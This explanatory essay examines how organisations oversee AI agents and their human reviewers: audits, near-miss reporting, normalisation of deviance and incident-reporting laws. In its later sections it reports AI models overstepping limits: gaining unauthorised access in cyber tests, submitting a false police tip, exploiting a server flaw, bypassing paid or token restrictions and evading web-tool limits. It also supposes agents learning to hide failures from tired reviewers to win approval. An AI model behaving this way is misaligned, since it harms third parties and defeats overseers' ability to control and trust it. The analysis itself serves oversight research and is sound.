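If reviewers can be overloaded, biased or too friendly with the people they check, an organisation may want somebody to check the reviewers. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed a way to do this in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). The idea comes from theories of democracy, in which citizens can trust a government partly because courts, elections and fixed terms guard against officials abusing their power. Laux wants similar safeguards for human oversight, in case overseers are incompetent or have the wrong motives.

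The EDPS summarises the proposal as six principles. An organisation should justify using the system at all and publish the results of testing its human oversight. Overseers should serve limited terms or rotate, decide in groups and have narrowly defined powers. People affected by a decision should be able to challenge it in court, and the public should be able to find out whether the oversight is real or symbolic.

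Several of these principles address problems in Tirole's models. Rotation makes collusion harder, because a team lead who will move on next month has less time to trade favours with a developer. But a principal's knowledge grows with experience, so each new overseer starts with a lower E. Group decisions can dilute one person's bias, but members can also put in less effort or assume that somebody else has looked. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in their study of oversight of a hiring system, even with only two designated overseers, and called for clearer roles.

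Another layer of oversight repeats the problem if it does the same job with the same information. A manager who reads the team lead's summary of the developer's approvals depends on both of them for what he knows, and has less time for each command than either. He will accept nearly all of what he sees for the same reasons they did. Someone would then have to check the manager, and so on without end.

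The extra layer can do better by examining the reviewer's performance instead of deciding each case again. Suppose a tenth of the developer's approvals were mistakes. An auditor who thoroughly re-examined 50 of them, chosen at random, would find at least one mistake 99.5% of the time. The auditor can therefore learn a lot about the developer without knowing anything about most of the commands. When mistakes are much rarer, planted cases work better than random samples. Airports already use a system that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows security staff whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends this kind of test for people who oversee automated decisions.

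Such audits offer no remedy to people whose cases were not in the random sample. A high agreement rate is also as ambiguous as the high approval rate for coding agents' commands. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, but only the cases where the system was wrong could show whether the officers were deferring to it.

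The right to challenge a decision helps because it brings in someone with different information and a strong motive to use it. A patient can judge whether a test was medically justified better than a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on the case. But this check only works for people who know that a decision went against them and have the means to contest it, and Cigna expected few to try. Customers of the coding company might never learn that an agent's mistake had raised their bills. Laux's principles therefore need an auditor who looks for harm that nobody has complained about and has the power to make the company publish the results. The proposal is based on political theory, and no experiment has compared an organisation that follows all six principles with one that does not.

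## Do small failures reach people who can change the system?

A developer who refuses an agent's bad command blocks that command, but the agent may propose it again. Other people are usually responsible for retraining or redesigning the agent, as in Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, and they can fix only the failures they hear about.

Suppose the coding agent confuses two databases with similar names and empties a table. The table happens to be in a test copy, so this is a near miss. It leads to a lasting repair only if the news gets through seven steps:

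1. The failure occurs, and the agent empties the wrong table.
2. The developer notices that the table is empty.
3. The developer recognises this as the agent's failure, and doesn't assume that a colleague was tidying up.
4. The developer records what happened, including which table the agent was supposed to change.
5. The record goes up to the team lead or the manager.
6. Somebody compares it with other reports and sees that agents often confuse these names.
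7. A person with authority over the system changes it, for example by removing the agents' access to live databases.

Manheim and Homewood warn that searching logs for past errors works only if it can establish what happened. A log entry showing that an agent emptied a table looks the same whether or not that was the right table to empty.

### How many failures anyone sees

Suppose the company's agents make a million decisions a month and one in 10,000 is a failure, which gives 100 failures. People review a random 2% of the decisions. If they notice 13.6% of the failures in front of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, the expected number they see is

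1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.136 ≈ 0.27.

The people who can change the system see no small failures in about three months out of four. They see two or more, the fewest that could suggest a pattern, in only 3% of months. If each of the five later steps works 90% of the time, about one failure every six months leads to a change, out of some 600 that occur in that time.

The manager may take a month without reports as good news, but it is weak evidence. If people review n decisions, notice a share d of the failures and see none, the manager can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about

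3 / (n × d).

With 20,000 reviewed decisions and perfect reviewers, that limit would be 150 failures per million decisions. If reviewers notice 13.6% of failures, it is about 1,100 per million, eleven times the true number.

Reviewing ten times as many decisions would raise the expected number of failures seen each month from 0.27 to 2.7, but would take ten times the work. If software instead picked out the 2% of decisions that looked most suspicious, and these included half of the failures, the same reviewers would see 6.8 a month.

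Anthropic used this kind of selection on its own records. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review.

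The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four occurred in tests built by one outside partner, which had mistakenly connected its supposedly isolated environment to the internet. Comparing the cases therefore pointed to a shared cause that could be fixed once. But a search for serious intrusions may miss smaller failures that might warn of a different problem.

### How aviation collects near misses

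On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after a controller cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in 1976, gave the American industry a way to share such warnings.

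Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Unlike the FAA, which regulates aviation, NASA cannot punish people. NASA's analysts read the reports, sometimes call the reporter for more detail, and remove anything that could identify them. They send alerts about urgent hazards and publish the anonymous reports in a searchable database.

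People also have a selfish reason to report their own violations, such as a pilot straying from an assigned altitude. If the FAA finds out about the violation in some other way, it will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, provided they broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

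NASA has received more than two million reports, but Denmark provides better evidence that protection encourages reporting. A Danish law passed in 2001 promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. Flying in Denmark did not become sixty times more dangerous in that year, so most of the increase must have come from kinds of failures that people had previously not reported.

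It is harder to show that the reports prevent accidents. Air travel has become much safer since 1976, but cockpit warning systems, engines and training have also improved. NASA cautions that the number of reports about a problem does not measure how common the problem is, because people choose whether to report. The argument for the system rests mainly on cases in which somebody read about a hazard, such as a confusing chart or runway sign, and corrected it.

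The coding company could copy the main features by not disciplining developers who promptly report their own careless approvals, and by sending the reports to someone who does not assess their work. The company also has an advantage over the airlines of 1974, because software can log every command even if nobody admits a mistake. But only the developer can report what they believed when they approved a command, because the log does not record it.

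### Do small failures predict large ones?

The best-known statistic in near-miss reporting comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for each accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers have since drawn this ratio as a triangle and concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom will proportionally reduce the major injuries at the top.

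Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, criticized both the ratio and the conclusion in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the numbers. Even if the numbers were right, many minor accidents could never have caused a major injury, so preventing those accidents would not prevent major injuries.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, supports Manuele's view. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken its low rate of personal injuries for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. How often workers tripped or fell had little to do with whether a tower would overfill with flammable liquid. Similarly, in a 2000 study of American airlines, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have a higher risk of passenger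 deaths, and if anything had a slightly lower one. Careful airlines may record more of their incidents.

Near misses can still be useful. The United crew's escape predicted the TWA crash very well because the same misunderstanding caused both. A small failure helps predict a large one when they share a cause, but the total number of small failures can be misleading when most of them have other causes.

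Suppose the coding agents produce 1,000 small failures a month, of which 950 are badly formatted files and 50 are commands aimed at the wrong database. Better formatting could remove 90% of the formatting failures and reduce the total to 145. The manager's monthly report would show an improvement of more than 85%, but the risk of losing live data would be the same. The company should therefore sort failures by cause and consider what harm each one could have caused in slightly different circumstances.

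### Failures that another layer catches

Layers of protection can hide failures, as the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In a system with redundant defences, a breach of one has no immediate visible effect, so people may not notice or repair it. Meanwhile, pressure to work faster and more cheaply wears the defences down. The safety of one worker's shortcut then depends on other people's shortcuts, which that worker cannot see.

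Suppose that routine changes to the company's settings have a 2% chance each month of disabling the access rule that keeps agents out of live data. If nobody tests the rule, the chance that it no longer works after t months is

1 − 0.98ᵗ,

which comes to 22% after one year and 52% after three. As long as the developer refuses every command that would touch live data, nothing goes wrong and nobody finds out. The manager still counts two layers, although by then there is probably only one.

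This is a serious objection to relying on layers, but it is fairly easy to answer. The company can test the rule every month, which keeps the chance that it is broken at about 2% or less. It can also record which layer stopped each harmful command. If the developer refuses a command that the access rule should have blocked, the live data are safe but the rule has failed, and the company should report that failure just as it would report a deletion.

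### Warnings that become normal

A report can reach the right people without leading them to change anything. Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describes how this happened at NASA over several years. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings in the booster joints, but it damaged one on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers reported the damage, analysed it and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and managers formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, engineers and managers repeated the procedure, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable.

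Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People gradually start to treat a departure from the original standard as normal because nothing terrible follows. NASA's engineers noticed, recorded and escalated the failures. The managers who received the reports had the authority to stop flights, but by then they had learned to see the damage as acceptable.

Safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. Before Challenger, 24 shuttle flights had come back. If the true chance of losing a shuttle had been 4% on every flight, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been

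0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

The same could happen at the coding company. The first time an agent writes files outside its project, the team lead investigates and finds no damage. By the tenth time, she may have listed it as known behaviour and turned off the alert. She is not necessarily wrong, because some alerts are harmless and a company that never relaxed a limit would soon be unable to work. Normalisation is much easier to identify after a disaster than before one. One safeguard is to write down in advance what would count as unacceptable, so that anyone who later wants to change the limit has to argue for it openly.

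### Reasons not to report

The person who notices a failure often has the most to lose by reporting it. A developer who reports an agent's mistake may have to admit having approved it, and will have to spend time filling out the report. Most of the benefit goes to other people, who won't know that the report prevented an accident.

Records can also make an honest team look worse. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital units and expected the better-led ones to have fewer medication errors. They had more on record, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to discuss errors. If the coding company's manager pays a bonus to the team with the fewest reported incidents, the bonus could go to the team that hides the most incidents.

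Fear is only part of the explanation. In a 2012 study, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared patients' medical records with hospitals' reporting systems. Staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients, and they did not think they were supposed to report most of the others. Protection from punishment would not have led them to report those events, but a clear list of what to report might have. In a company that uses AI, such a list would need to include failures that did no harm.

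### When approvals become training data

A careless approval does more damage if an AI developer uses it to train models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that companies commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents by how often they complete tasks and how often users disapprove. If a company counts each approval as a success, a harmful command that a tired reviewer accepts becomes an example for the next model to follow. If reviewers approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, 86% of those commands would enter the data as successes.

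Training on approvals could also reward agents for being easy to approve. Suppose an agent can explain a command in full or give a short, confident summary, and that 1% of its commands are harmful:

| | Full explanation | Confident summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve good commands | 95% | 99% |
| Reviewers approve harmful commands | 50% | 90% |
| All commands approved | 94.6% | 98.9% |

These invented figures illustrate the mechanism. Training that rewards approval favours the summary, and without anyone at the company intending it, the company sees its approval rate rise while reviewers stop catching most of the harmful commands they used to catch. Mitchell and colleagues add that a model might learn which failures its overseers rarely detect, and choose plans or explanations that hide problems from them.

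The warning is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The paper cites research in which users preferred models that flattered them, and other research in which agents concealed failed steps, but it reports no case of tired reviewers making an agent harder to oversee. Companies also increasingly use feedback from AI models in place of human feedback, which changes the problem but may not solve it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. They also suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw logs and watching whether the agent's style changes as its overseers tire. A company that plants test errors could also exclude from the training data any session in which the reviewer missed one.

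### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and left the name and contact fields blank.

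The tip was marked as spam and the website never forwarded it to the police, so no detective spent time on it. But this also meant that the police, who were the most likely to complain, didn't know about it. Rasmussen described this situation, in which one layer catches an error and nobody at the earlier layer hears about it. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

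Anthropic seems not to have known about the incident for most of that time. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover it. If so, Anthropic told the police within 19 days of finding out. *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (Sizov, 2026, in Ukrainian) adds that the company found its latest cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July. The discovery therefore came from searching past records rather than from someone watching the model work.

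Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the cases into four groups. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

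Fortune reports that the company is also modifying its training because it considers most of the cases forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Cutting off access is the more dependable remedy for this failure because it prevents the model from reaching a police website at all. It doesn't help customers whose agents still use the web. They depend on the new training, whose results are not yet known. Persistence also seems a poor explanation for the false tip, since nothing had blocked the model and Anthropic had told it to invent and perform tasks on live pages. The people who designed that exercise contributed to the failure, and retraining the model will not change how they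 design the next one.

An earlier repair probably would not have stopped the tip either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built after the July disclosures. It detects models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For failures it recognises, this could cut the time to detection from months to seconds. But Haiku was supposed to have web access, so its access was not unexpected.

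Anthropic got news of a harmless failure to people who could change its systems, and it compared that failure with others before acting. It also told the public, which companies seldom do about incidents this small. It withheld the names of most organisations involved, partly at their request, and left out details that could expose weaknesses in their systems. These omissions are reasonable, but they leave other AI companies with less to learn from than pilots get from NASA's database, which removes names and keeps most of the technical detail.

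### What companies must report by law

None of the three best-known laws on reporting AI incidents appears to have required Anthropic to disclose the false tip. The European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act mostly require reports of serious harm:

| | AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
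|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Large developers of such models |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | Largely the same as in California |
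| Who receives it | The national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How soon | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
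| Do near misses count? | No | Only in the case of deception | Only in the case of deception |
| Start date | In practice, December 2027 for stand-alone systems | In force since 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

According to the European Parliament, the AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply. Under a separate duty, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Like Article 73, that duty concerns incidents that have caused serious harm.

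The Californian law makes a narrow exception for one type of near miss, deception by a model. A developer must report a model that deceives it to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The false tip does not qualify because the model misled the police, not Anthropic, and the risk was far from catastrophic.

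There are good reasons not to require reports of most near misses. If every mistaken command had to be reported, regulators would receive millions of reports and could read almost none, and companies would have a reason not to look for failures. Aviation requires reports of accidents and invites reports of lesser events through NASA, with protection for those who send them. None of the three laws creates an equivalent for AI. SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees raise concerns anonymously within the company, but this channel is for catastrophic dangers and violations of the law.

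All three laws also start the deadline only when the company learns of an incident, and most of the delay in Philadelphia apparently came before that. With a 72-hour deadline, the police would have heard at most 16 days sooner. Article 72 of the AI Act, on post-market monitoring, deals more directly with detection. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, but it does not specify how many decisions anyone must review or what share of failures the review must find.
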